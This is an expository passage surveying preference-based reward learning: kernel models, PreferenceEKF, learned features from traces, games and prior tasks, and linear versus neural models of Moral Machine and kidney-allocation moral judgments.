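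The kernel has a single θ for all features, so units matter too. If a designer switches one feature from metres to centimetres without rescaling it, options a metre apart become 100 units apart, and data about one no longer informs estimates for the other. In mini-golf, too large a θ would make the robot learn about each target separately, and too small a θ would make it estimate similar scores for two neighbouring targets that score 9 and 2.

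A linear reward can itself be a Gaussian process. If the weights have independent normal distributions with equal variance, the covariance between two options' rewards is proportional to the sum of the products of their feature values. Using this sum as the kernel would make the model linear without changing the rest of the method. The two models therefore differ in what they assume about similarity. Under the linear kernel, every answer affects the estimates for distant options, whereas the radial basis kernel confines its effect to nearby ones. This makes the radial basis kernel safer when the reward is nonlinear, but it needs more answers than necessary when the reward is linear.

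### Guarantees for kernel methods

Two theoretical papers from 2026 analyse learning when the reward belongs to a known kernel's function space. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) considers a learner that repeatedly chooses pairs of options and sees which one wins. It uses a "dueling kernel", which measures the similarity of two pairs instead of two options. For pairs (a, b) and (c, d), the usual form is:

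k(a, c) − k(a, d) − k(b, c) + k(b, d)

The dueling kernel is the covariance between the reward differences of two comparisons. The fitted model then needs one coefficient per comparison, whereas Bıyık and colleagues track two rewards for each. The kernel also gives a formula for the uncertainty about any pair, as linear models do, so a program can use it in the same way to choose which questions to ask and where to be cautious.

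*Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to sequences of actions whose effects the learner also has to discover. People compare whole episodes, and the aim is for the average loss per comparison to approach zero. With the logistic curve, the difficulty depends on the reciprocal of γ, the factor that weakened the guarantee for linear rewards when reward differences could be large, so using a kernel does not remove that problem.

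Both analyses take the kernel as given, and neither helps a designer choose one.

### Uncertainty for neural networks

Neural networks don't need a hand-written kernel, but it is hard to measure how uncertain their rewards are. The usual workaround is an ensemble of networks. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) proposes PreferenceEKF, which needs less computation.

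Their standard reward network has two hidden layers of 64 units, and so more than 4,000 weights. A Gaussian distribution over 4,000 weights needs a covariance matrix with 16 million entries. PreferenceEKF instead lets the weights vary in only 200 directions:

weights = A z + w₀

Here z is a list of 200 numbers, and A and w₀ stay fixed. To find A and w₀, the program first trains the network on eight comparisons and saves 200 snapshots of its weights during training. The final weights become w₀, and the main directions in which the snapshots vary become the columns of A. The covariance matrix for z has only 40,000 entries.

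After each answer, an extended Kalman filter updates the distribution over z. It approximates the Bradley-Terry probability with a straight line near the current estimate, then shifts the estimate in proportion to the gap between the actual and predicted answers. The filter uses only the newest answer, so it doesn't have to retrain on old ones. To choose a question, the program samples 100 values of z, converts each into a full network, and calculates the information gain from the networks' predictions.

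Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 datasets of simulated walking robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and maze navigation. Each run used 60 comparisons after the initial eight. The answers were simulated, and roughly 5% to 15% of them were wrong. They scored each method by the log-likelihood of new answers, averaged over the course of learning, and repeated every test 12 times.

| Method | Gain from choosing questions instead of random ones | PreferenceEKF's lead, both with chosen questions |
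|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 (p = 0.077) | – |
| Five separate networks | 0.12 (p < 0.001) | 0.05 (p < 0.001) |
| One network with units switched off at random | −0.02 (p = 0.825) | 0.25 (p < 0.001) |
| Laplace approximation for the whole network | 0.04 (p = 0.011) | 0.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Sampling only the last layer's weights | 0.03 (p < 0.001) | 0.01 (p = 0.064) |

PreferenceEKF learned well, but its scores with chosen and random questions were not significantly different, and Zhou and Biyik conclude that active querying only matches random querying for this method. Most of its advantage must therefore come from how it represents and updates the network. It kept its lead when every method used only five sampled networks, and when the researchers removed the eight initial comparisons and used random directions for A.

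The closest competitor trains most of the network conventionally and keeps a distribution only over the last layer, which amounts to a linear reward on learned features. It performed about as well as PreferenceEKF but took 780 minutes, compared with 12 for PreferenceEKF. Both methods combine structure with flexibility, since PreferenceEKF also restricts the network to 200 directions determined by early training.

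These networks learned from only 68 comparisons, but the simulated answers came from a known reward, which for walking robots depends largely on forward speed. The test also measured prediction, and the large differences in log-likelihood had almost no effect on what the robots did. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards using recorded behaviour, all five methods gave similar results, equal to or slightly worse than training on the true reward.

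With labels from crowd workers, none of the methods predicted well, and choosing the questions did not help any of them. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the workers had different preferences, which a single Gaussian distribution around one reward can't represent. They did not fit a separate reward to each worker, which would have tested this explanation. In mini-golf, where the robot learned from one person at a time, choosing the questions did help.

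Images pose a further problem, because the computation needed for the filter's update grows with the cube of its input size, and ten small colour frames contain 211,680 numbers. Zhou and Biyik therefore took an image network already trained on photographs, fine-tuned it on 150 initial comparisons, and used it to reduce each clip to an embedding of 512 numbers. PreferenceEKF then did about as well as an ensemble, and chosen questions beat random ones in some of the three tasks but not in others. Most of what the reward model needed to interpret the images came from the photographs rather than from preferences.

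## Can the features be learned from something cheaper than comparisons?

A linear reward needs few comparisons because somebody has already chosen the features. Several research teams have tried to keep this advantage without choosing the features by hand. They learn the features from another source of data, such as recorded games or earlier tasks, and use comparisons only to fit a small set of weights:

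R(x) = w · φ(x)

The feature map φ is a function (usually a neural network) that turns a raw description of an option, such as joint positions or pixels, into a short list of numbers. With φ fixed, the reward is linear, so the earlier results about linear rewards apply.

This design needs fewer comparisons but requires other data to learn the features. Suppose a flexible model needs 1,000 comparisons from each passenger, and a weighted sum of learned features needs 50. If collecting the data for the features takes as much effort as 3,000 comparisons, the design takes about three times as much effort as the flexible model for one passenger, and less in total once there are four. It therefore saves effort when many people or tasks share the features, or when the other data are easy to collect or already exist.

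Errors in the features also carry over to the reward. If each feature j is wrong by up to eⱼ, the reward can be wrong by up to the sum of |wⱼ| × eⱼ over all features. With a weight of 10, an error of 0.1 in one feature can shift the reward by 1. As long as φ stays fixed, this error acts like approximation error.

### An extra feature from the same comparisons

The neural driving feature of Katz and colleagues is a useful baseline because it is learned from comparisons alone. Four hand-coded features measure lane position, speed, heading and closeness to another car. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units adds a fifth, and training adjusts the network and the weights on all five features together.

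Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions chosen to suit the hand-coded model. They all then answered the same 75 test questions. The network has about 600 parameters, and Katz and colleagues trained it on only 70 answers per driver. For each driver, they repeated the training 40 times and kept the five networks that best predicted the other 30 answers.

Adding the fifth feature improved test accuracy for 14 of the 15 drivers, by between 2% and 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-coded features already predicted best. The fifth feature also made the best trajectories visibly different between drivers, whereas with the hand-coded features alone they were nearly identical for all but one driver. Fourteen of the 15 trajectories were still safe.

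So 70 comparisons can be enough to learn a small nonlinear feature if the reward already has four sensible ones. Katz and colleagues compared the result only with the original four features, but squares and products of those four might have done as well. They also warn that a reward made entirely of neural features may need too much data.

### Guiding a robot through one feature

A person who knows which feature the robot is missing can teach it directly. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) introduced the feature trace, a movement along which the value of one feature steadily falls. To teach a robot arm to keep a cup away from a laptop, a person guides the arm outwards from above the laptop, in several directions and from several heights.

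Every earlier state in a trace should have a higher feature value than every later one. A trace of 31 states therefore gives 465 ordered pairs, and ten such traces give 4,650. The program fits a neural network to these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, using feature values in place of rewards. It also treats the starting points of different traces as tied with each other, and likewise their end points, so that the traces share a scale.

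The pairs in a trace are not independent, but the order of 31 states can still carry up to 113 bits, compared with one bit for a comparison. The useful amount is smaller because neighbouring states are so similar. The main advantage of a trace is that it describes one feature, so the person doesn't have to weigh the laptop against everything else that matters, as they do when comparing two whole trajectories.

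In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) report that four expert traces were enough to learn simple features, such as height above the table or distance from a laptop. A feature that penalised passing over or between two objects needed more traces. The network received 27 numbers giving the positions of the robot's joints and nearby objects. Adding the hand's orientation made training surprisingly difficult because of accidental correlations, so the researchers still chose part of the structure by hand, supplying either positions or orientations.

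The next experiment tested whether the learned features led to better rewards. In three tasks, the robot had two features and lacked a third. One method learned the missing feature from up to ten traces and set its weight from a physical correction. The other, a deep network that was also given the two known features, learned the whole reward from up to ten demonstrations. Demonstrations contained more states on average than traces, but the rewards built on traces were closer to the true reward at every amount of data (p < 0.0001) and led to better trajectories.

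Twelve people new to the method then taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to random ones. Combined with an expert's corrections, these features also gave more accurate rewards than the deep network did with expert demonstrations on the physical robot.

The test favoured traces in one respect, because the true rewards were weighted sums of exactly the features that people taught. The researchers also told participants, nearly all of whom had a technical background, which features to teach. A person who wants a "comfortable" movement may not know where comfort is high or how to guide an arm steadily away from it. In the 2022 article, people also taught every feature from scratch. This usually beat the deep network, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

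Neither paper fits the weights to comparisons. The 2022 article notes that any method that accepts features, including one based on comparisons, could use the learned ones, but its experiments use corrections and demonstrations.

### Features from recorded games

Recordings of behaviour contain information about the world even if nobody has judged them. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) use this information to learn rewards for Atari games from just 12 recordings of play, ranked from worst to best. Their method, Bayesian REX, has two stages.

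The first stage trains a network to reduce each screen to an embedding of 64 numbers. The network learns to use the embedding to predict the next screen, identify the player's action, estimate how far apart in time two screens are, and reconstruct the original image. It also learns from the ranking. Brown and colleagues worried that an embedding trained on so few preferences alone would overfit, and found that combining the ranking with the other tasks worked better than using either alone.

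The second stage freezes the network and learns a distribution over the 64 weights in its last layer. Because the reward is linear in the embedding, the program can add up the embeddings in each recorded game once and reuse the totals for every weight vector. It can draw 100,000 weight vectors in about five minutes on a laptop. An older Bayesian method would need more than ten hours of training for a single draw, because it has to solve the game again for every candidate reward.

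Brown and colleagues trained a policy on the average of the sampled rewards and compared its game score with that of T-REX, an earlier method that fits a whole network to the same ranking.

| Game | Best of the 12 recordings | Bayesian REX | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 1,033 |

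Using the comparisons to train only the last layer therefore did no obvious harm. But the ranking came from the true scores, so it contained no human mistakes. The two methods also differed in how they trained the rest of the network.

Twelve games make 66 pairs, but ranking them all gives only about 29 bits of information, far too little to determine 64 weights. The distribution over weights should therefore be wide, and Brown and colleagues use its width to look for policies that might exploit a wrong reward. For each policy, they calculate the average predicted reward and a pessimistic value, the 5th percentile across the sampled weights.

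In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing had an average predicted reward of 102.5, higher than any of four policies trained on the true score. Its games ran for almost 100,000 steps, so a small positive reward at each step could add up. The 5th percentile of its predicted reward was −1,557, which showed that the high average was misleading.

The same check worked less well in Breakout:

| Breakout policy | True score | Average prediction | 5th percentile | 5th percentile after two more rankings |
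|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest of four partly trained policies | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Strongest of the four | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Policy trained on the most probable learned reward | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 289.1 |
| Doing nothing | 0.0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −13.5 |

Before the extra rankings were added, ranking by the 5th percentile put the best policy last and doing nothing above the weakest trained policy. The best policy reached rows of bricks that no recorded game had reached, so the model had no evidence that hitting them was good. Brown and colleagues then added one game from the best policy, ranked above the original 12, and one from the do-nothing policy, ranked below them. This corrected the order of all the policies in the table without changing the embedding. The features were already adequate, but the model had lacked information about how to weight them in unfamiliar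 games.

### A starting point from earlier tasks

Earlier tasks can supply comparisons as well as features. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) trains a reward network on ten robot tasks before asking people for preferences on a new one. It then adapts every weight in the network, whereas the common design adapts only the last layer.

They use meta-learning, which looks for initial weights that a few steps of training can adapt to a new task. If ψ stands for the initial weights, Dᵢ for the comparisons from task i, and L for the prediction loss, the program minimises:

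sum over tasks of L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ)

The expression ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ) gives the weights after one training step of size α on task i. The program therefore evaluates the starting weights ψ by how well the network works after that step. For instance, opening and closing a drawer need different rewards, but a network that already tracks the drawer may need only a small change to reward either one.

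Hejna and Sadigh tested the method on six new tasks with simulated answers, giving it one twentieth of the comparisons that PEBBLE originally used. For opening a drawer, this reduced the number from 25,000 to 1,250. The method still reached a success rate near 100% on almost all the tasks, while PEBBLE failed to learn useful policies with the smaller budget. On three tasks, halving the smaller budget made little difference.

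The factor of 20 does not include the data for the first ten tasks. Those comparisons were easy to collect because the tasks already had reward functions, which could label any number of pairs automatically. In a new setting, somebody would have to write reward functions for the earlier tasks, collect human answers, or obtain policies trained for those tasks. Hejna and Sadigh suggest that such a policy could provide labels if its behaviour is treated as better for its task than the behaviour of other policies.

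When real people answered the questions, the pretrained reward again did better than PEBBLE at closing a window, a task PEBBLE failed completely. People found the pretrained method's questions easier in the manipulation tasks, probably because the robot soon began to interact with objects and the two clips looked different. But questions chosen because the networks disagreed often showed nearly identical movements, so Hejna and Sadigh let people skip questions and added more random ones.

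In another test, a physical arm used policies trained in simulation with artificial answers to reach a hidden goal or push a block to one. The arm finished about 6 centimetres from both reaching goals, compared with 10 and 13 centimetres for PEBBLE. The block finished 19 and 6 centimetres from its two goals, compared with 28 and 17 centimetres for PEBBLE. These tasks suit pretraining particularly well because only the goal's location was new.

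Adapting a whole network to a new task can overwrite what it learned from old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Whenever new answers arrive, Hejna and Sadigh restart from a saved copy of the pretrained weights and train on all the answers so far. This worked better than continuing from the latest weights.

Another way to avoid overwriting is low-rank adaptation, which was developed for language models. It keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to each layer, the product of two narrow matrices. Removing the correction restores the old reward exactly. There are also fewer parameters to learn from the new comparisons. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights, while a rank-4 correction to it has 2,048. But a low-rank correction may be unable to represent a reward that differs from the old one in too many ways.

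### Asking people for their reasons

A person who picks one of two options can often name the features that decided the choice. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses these reasons to learn the weights of known features faster. In its main task, a forager chooses between mushrooms that differ in texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. The forager can be asked which mushroom is better, which value of each feature is better, and which features mattered to the choice.

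The last question lets the program create extra data. If the forager mentions only colour, the program assumes that the preference would stay the same if the two mushrooms swapped any combination of their other features, such as weight and smell. One answer about mushrooms that differ in all six features then produces 31 more comparisons.

For a linear reward, these extra answers have a simple meaning. Let Δⱼ be the chosen mushroom's value of feature j minus the rejected one's, and let colour be feature 1. An error-free comparison by itself shows only that

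w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + w₆Δ₆ > 0

If the preference survives every exchange, then

w₁Δ₁ > |w₂Δ₂| + … + |w₆Δ₆|

The second condition limits the size of all five other weights, which a single comparison can't do. But the condition holds only if the forager mentioned everything that mattered. If smell also mattered, and swapping the smells would have reversed the choice, half of the 32 answers are wrong.

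In simulations with perfect answers, combining all three kinds of question produced more accurate rewards from fewer pairs of mushrooms than using comparisons alone. The advantage was largest when only one of the six features affected the reward. Peng and colleagues found a similar benefit in a flight-booking task with real written descriptions, such as a wish for the fewest stops. GPT-4 marked which of eight listed features each description referred to.

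These results count pairs of options. A pair of mushrooms can require one overall choice, six feature choices and a description, so the reduction in answers is smaller than the reduction in pairs. To measure effort, Peng and colleagues recruited 36 people and gave each person one of three questionnaires, with 12 people per questionnaire. People who answered all three kinds of question didn't report significantly more difficulty or frustration than people who only compared mushrooms. Those who answered the feature choices without giving a description did find the task harder and more frustrating. The longer questionnaire oddly seemed easier than the shorter one, but with 12 people per group, this may be due to differences between the participants.

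The participants also worked from reward functions the researchers gave them, so the study shows that people can explain a known scoring rule, which may be easier than explaining their own tastes.

### What the learned features leave out

All of these methods need fewer comparisons because they assume that the new reward resembles something in the earlier data. When it doesn't, the model is again missing a feature that the reward depends on.

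Suppose a feature map trained on many passengers keeps a car's speed but discards how hard it brakes, and the two have a correlation of 0.6 in the training data. A new passenger cares only about avoiding hard braking. The best linear prediction from speed accounts for 0.6², or 36%, of the variation in this passenger's reward, and more comparisons can't recover the other 64%. The learned weight on speed will be negative, so a car that maximises the learned reward will drive slowly and may still brake hard.

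Katz and colleagues had a small version of this problem. Their network received the distance between the two cars but not which one was ahead, so its feature could not distinguish driving in front from driving behind. When they added an input that distinguished the two, the network learned that one driver preferred to be in front. The list of eight flight features is also incomplete. It does not include legroom, so GPT-4 has no feature to mark when a traveller explains that legroom matters most.

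Pretraining can also favour the wrong behaviour even when the right features are available. When people taught Hejna and Sadigh's robot to close a door, PEBBLE made real progress without pretraining on earlier tasks, because slamming the arm into the door was enough. The pretrained reward encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to do better when a new task is very different from the earlier ones, but they didn't test how different it has to be.

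In Bobu and colleagues' method, the robot asks for a new feature trace when someone's corrections make little sense under its current features. With comparisons, a designer can instead add a flexible feature and check whether the model then predicts new answers better. In the driving study, the gains were small for people whom the hand-coded features already described well and larger for the others. The check needs answers that the model hasn't trained on, and Katz and colleagues used 75 from each driver, more than they used to train the feature.

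## Which kind of model predicts human moral judgments better?

A neural network predicts people's moral judgments better than a weighted sum of features, but only if it is trained on a very large number of judgments. The weighted sum can then match the network if researchers use the network to identify the missing features. The main evidence comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors which of two groups a driverless car should spare when it has to hit one of them. Visitors from more than 200 countries have made roughly 40 million of these decisions.

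### Three choice models and a network

In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) analysed 15,226,477 decisions on dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The groups are drawn from 20 types of character, such as a girl, an old man, a female doctor, a criminal or a dog. The car must swerve to spare one of the groups, and in some dilemmas one group is crossing illegally.

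They fitted three choice models, which give each side a value v. The utilitarian model adds up the characters:

v = Σ uᵢ lᵢ

Here lᵢ is the number of characters of type i on that side, and uᵢ is a learned weight. The deontological model ignores the characters and adds up moral principles:

v = Σ λₘ fₘ

The feature fₘ is 1 if principle m applies to that side and 0 if it doesn't, and λₘ is the principle's weight. The model has two principles, a penalty if saving the side requires the car to swerve and a penalty if its pedestrians are crossing illegally. The hybrid model combines the other two, which gives it 22 weights:

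v = Σ uᵢ lᵢ + Σ λₘ fₘ

All three models turn values into choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, so they are linear rewards in everything but name.

The neural network has more than 3,000 parameters. It receives the same information as the hybrid but takes in both sides at once and predicts the decision directly. It can therefore learn that a character's value depends on who is on the other side. No reward function can express this, because it scores each option by itself.

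Agrawal and colleagues trained the models on samples of different sizes and tested them on dilemmas that weren't in the training data. The choice models did well with small samples and barely improved with larger ones, while the network started out worse but overtook them as the samples grew. An earlier conference paper, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), analysed 12,478,340 of the decisions. It reported that the network's performance levelled off with samples above 100,000 decisions, by which point the network outperformed the choice models. The choice models would therefore have predicted better in a laboratory study with a few hundred participants.

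Even with all the data, the network beat the hybrid by only 76.8% to 75.6%. The Akaike information criterion, a standard score that penalises a model for each extra parameter, also favoured the network. But this is weak evidence that the extra complexity is worthwhile, because the penalty does not grow with the number of decisions, so it is negligible when millions of them contribute to the rest of the score.

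### Correcting a simple model against a flexible one

To improve the hybrid, a researcher would normally look at the dilemmas where its predictions differ most from people's answers. In a large dataset, many of these differences are noise. Suppose half the population would swerve in a certain dilemma, and 100 people answer it. The share who swerve will typically differ from 50% by 5 percentage points. Among 10,000 dilemmas like this, the largest difference will be about 20 points, even if the model correctly predicts 50% for every one.

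Agrawal and colleagues instead compare the hybrid with the network, a method they call scientific regret minimization. Let f be the true share of people who would make a given choice, g the choice model's prediction, and y the share in the data, which contains noise with variance σ². Then:

average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + σ²

If the network's prediction f̂ replaces the data, the noise term disappears and two others take its place:

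average of (f̂ − g)² = average of (f − g)² + average of (f̂ − f)² + 2 × average of (f − g)(f̂ − f)

The network is the better guide if the two new terms add up to less than σ². Suppose the choice model is typically wrong by 10 points and each dilemma has 25 answers, so the noise is typically about 10 points too. Half of the squared gap between the choice model and the data is then noise. If the network is typically wrong by 3 points, and its errors are unrelated to the choice model's, about 92% of the squared gap between the two models comes from the choice model's error. But if both models make the same mistake, the last term is negative and comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

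The hybrid's largest disagreement with the data is over a dilemma in which a car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and could swerve into a dog and three cats. According to the data, 99.4% of the 649 people who answered chose to kill the humans. The hybrid predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. Agrawal and colleagues looked up 44 similar dilemmas, and in each, 11.3% to 25.5% of people chose to kill the humans. They concluded that the hybrid didn't need correcting here.

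The 99.4% that they describe as noise can't be ordinary sampling noise. If the network's figure were right, the share among 649 independent answers would typically differ from it by 1.5 points, but this one differs by 83. A recording error or repeated answers from one source seems more likely. The network's prediction is still the better guide, because it draws on many similar dilemmas and one corrupted entry has little effect on it.

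Comparing the hybrid with the network also revealed real mistakes. In one dilemma from the conference paper, a car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and could swerve into a cat that is crossing legally. The choice model predicted that 41% of people would save the woman. The network predicted 80%, and 78% did. The choice model penalised the woman's side twice, for crossing illegally and for requiring a swerve, and together the penalties outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. People seem to apply a rule that humans come before animals, regardless of who is crossing legally.

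### Four rounds of added features

Agrawal and colleagues added this rule to the hybrid as a feature, then repeated the process. In the first round, they added six contrasts between the two sides: humans versus animals, old versus young, more versus fewer, male versus female, fat versus fit, and high versus low status. In the second, they added finer contrasts, such as doctors versus other people. In the third and fourth, they let the effect of each contrast depend on the signal and the car's path.

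| Model | Accuracy on new dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Deontological | 63.0% |
| Utilitarian | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | 75.6% |
| After round 1 | 76.0% |
| After round 2 | 76.4% |
| After round 3 | 76.4% |
| After round 4 | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

The models tied partly because the researchers stopped when the two scores were as close as possible. No model could do much better, since people disagree about these dilemmas. Predicting the most popular answer to every dilemma would be right 80.4% of the time, and even that figure is too high, because it uses the same answers to make and check the predictions.

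The structured model caught up with the flexible network only after Agrawal and colleagues had trained the network on millions of answers and used it to find where the structured model was wrong. Adding products of features would not have been an easy substitute. The six contrasts depend on so many characters at once that the researchers compare them to interactions of at least 20 features, and there are already more than 11,000 possible three-way interactions. The researchers also tried selecting features automatically, starting from the hybrid's features and their two- and three-way interactions. This produced a model with 181 features and an accuracy of 75.8%, lower than after the first round of the manual method.

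However, the Moral Machine's designers had built the six contrasts into the dilemmas, so someone who knew the design could have listed them without a network. The later rounds, which produced two thirds of the improvement, are better evidence that the network was needed. When Agrawal and colleagues gave the six contrasts to the network too, it did better with small samples and about the same with large ones, which suggests that it could already construct them itself when it had enough data.

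The final choice model has about 210 weights, roughly ten times as many as the hybrid. Agrawal and colleagues call it entirely interpretable. A reader can inspect every weight, but a single weight can be misleading on its own. For example, the weights for a man (0.339) and a dog (0.333) are almost equal, because a separate weight of 1.034 on the humans-against-animals contrast accounts for most of the difference in how people value them. The contrasts also make one side's value depend on the other side, so the final model is no longer a reward function that could score one group of pedestrians without reference to the other.

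### Three effects in new experiments

A pattern found by searching millions of decisions may exist only in that dataset. Agrawal and colleagues therefore preregistered predictions about three of the patterns and tested them on about 2,000 paid participants.

The first was that people partly exclude criminals from the rule that humans come before animals. Between 63% and 78% of participants saved a criminal rather than a dog, depending on the signal and the car's path. The figures were 79% to 91% for a homeless man, an old man or another adult man. All 18 comparisons between criminals and the others were significant.

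The second concerned children who cross illegally. In the Moral Machine data, 64% of people saved a boy who was crossing illegally in the car's path rather than an old man. When each side also included an adult, only 52% saved the boy's side. The added adults cancel out in a weighted sum, so the hybrid predicts no change. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child who breaks the rules, but not an adult. In the experiment, three of the four predicted differences were significant, and seven of the eight comparisons that should have shown no difference showed none. (One supplementary table gives these differences in the opposite direction, apparently because its column headings are swapped.)

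The third effect appears when there is no signal, so nobody knows whether a pedestrian is crossing legally. When a woman was in the car's path, the share of people who saved her was about halfway between the shares for legal and illegal crossing. People gave a man in the same position less benefit of the doubt, and only 14% saved him, compared with a halfway point of 25%. The same pattern held for athletes and large people, and all eight predictions for this effect were correct.

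### A theory as the starting point

Agrawal and colleagues used a network to improve a theory, but a theory can also help a network learn from less data. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) pretrained a network on the predictions of a psychological theory, then trained it further on human choices about gambles. Most people, for example, prefer a guaranteed $0 to an even chance of winning or losing $100, although both are worth the same on average.

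The theory, BEAST, combines an estimate of each gamble's expected value with four common tendencies, such as assuming the worst outcome and avoiding immediate regret. Bourgin and colleagues generated about 100,000 pairs of gambles, used BEAST to predict how often people would choose each gamble, and trained the network to reproduce those predictions. This stage needed no human answers. They then trained the network on real choices in very small steps, so that it kept most of what it had learned from the theory.

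On a 2015 competition dataset with only 90 pairs of gambles, an ordinary network that received the gambles' raw description had a mean squared error of 0.0739, BEAST had 0.0099, and the pretrained network had 0.0053. The competition's test set had only 30 pairs, so Bourgin and colleagues also collected 242,879 human judgments on 13,006 pairs and varied the share of the training set that the network received.

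| Share of the training set | Error without pretraining | Error with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (about 100 pairs) | 0.039 | 0.016 |
| 4% (about 420 pairs) | 0.020 | 0.0138 |
| 100% (about 10,400 pairs) | 0.00947 | 0.00945 |

The pretrained network did slightly better with 4% of the data than a random forest, the best non-neural model, did with all of it (0.0141). With all the data, pretraining sped up training but made almost no difference to the final error.

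A wrong theory therefore harms predictions less as a starting point than as a fixed form, because human data can correct it. Bourgin and colleagues tested their method on gambles, not moral dilemmas, but it only requires a theory that makes a numerical prediction for every case. The hybrid model makes such predictions for the Moral Machine and is accurate even with small samples, so it would be a natural starting point.

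### A linear model for each voter

The models of Agrawal and colleagues use the same weights for everyone. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed learning a separate linear model for each person and letting the models vote. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask each voter to compare pairs of options, ideally a few dozen.
2. Fit a reward model to each voter's answers.
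3. Combine the individual models into one that approximates everybody's preferences.
4. When a dilemma arises, use the combined model to work out how the voters would rank the available options, and apply a voting rule.

The second step combines a linear reward with the probit model. Noothigattu and colleagues applied the method to 18,254,285 Moral Machine comparisons from 1,303,778 voters.

The last step is easy. If one option has a higher reward than another under the combined model, any ranking that puts it above the other is at least as probable as the same ranking with the two swapped. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the option with the highest reward is therefore a winner under every voting rule that treats all options alike and never makes an option worse off for moving up in the rankings. Most common voting rules meet both conditions, so the car can pick the option with the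 highest reward without having to choose among these rules. Any conflict between voters still has to be settled in the third step, which combines their models into one.

A single linear reward fitted to voters' pooled comparisons can contradict a preference that every voter shares. Averaging the voters' weights would avoid this, because if every voter's weights favour one option, so does the average. But averaging gives more influence to voters with larger weights, and a voter's weights can be large just because that voter answered consistently.

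There is also little data for each person. Moral Machine voters made an average of 14 comparisons each, which provide at most 14 bits, too little to determine even the hybrid's 22 weights accurately. One response is to assume that people's weights are normally distributed around a group average, so that other people's answers help estimate each person's weights. Kim and colleagues took this approach in 2018, and *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger, 2020) compared it with a neural network on simulated Moral Machine participants. The network predicted better when the simulated weights were not normally distributed. However, it learned only what the group tended to choose, and further training on eight of a person's own answers didn't significantly improve its predictions. All the simulated people had linear rewards, so the comparison tests the assumption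 that weights are normally distributed, not whether people's rewards are linear.

### How people explain their choices

A model can also fail to match how people reason, and their choices alone may not show this. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should receive a donated kidney. Each person discussed which facts about patients mattered, then made three choices, each between two patients who differed in features such as expected years of life gained, number of dependents and years on the waiting list.

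Some of the reasoning was close to a linear reward. Four people gave each patient points for favourable features, and many said their approach was best described as giving features priority weights, though they could say only which features counted for more, not how much more. Other habits don't fit fixed weights on the listed features, and some are harder to accommodate than others.

| Habit | Example from the interviews | Can a linear reward represent it? |
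|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Having dependents matters, but not how many | Yes, with a yes-or-no feature |
| Interactions | Dependents matter more if the patient is young | Yes, with an interaction term |
| Ignoring small differences | A two-year gap in waiting time is too small to count | Not in general |
| Weights that depend on the comparison | Waiting time counts for more when the patients are otherwise similar | Not in general |
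| Changing one's mind | Dependents stop mattering after some reflection | Only if the weights change |

Half of the participants used thresholds or other nonlinear versions of a feature. Keswani and colleagues argue that these habits make linear models hard to justify for moral decisions. They suggest combining weights with decision rules, and fitting both the model's form and its weights to each person.

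When people ignore small differences, their preferences can be impossible to fit with any reward function, including a neural network that scores each patient separately. One participant put years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years, and three invented patients would gain 20, 16 and 12 years and have no, one and two dependents, respectively. The participant would choose the second patient over the first and the third over the second because of dependents, but the first over the third because of years of life. These preferences form a cycle, which separate scores can't reproduce. A model that receives both patients at once, as the Moral Machine network receives both groups, could learn this pattern.

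The interviews can't show how often such habits change a decision, because each person made only three choices and their explanations may not match what led to them. In an earlier study, many people also changed their answers to two of the comparisons when asked again, so linear models might do better on easier cases. Still, 4 of the 20 people changed their minds about a feature during the interview, and 6 were unsure of some of their judgments. A model might not predict these people's next answers even with a perfect record of their past ones.

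Two people can also choose the same patient for different reasons. Some participants counted waiting time because a long wait suggests urgent need, others because patients suffer on dialysis, and others because it's fair to serve people in order. A model could give waiting time the same weight for all of them and predict their current choices equally well. If a new treatment made dialysis painless, participants concerned about suffering would have less reason to count waiting time, but those concerned about fairness would have as much reason as before.

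### Predicting a judgment and endorsing it

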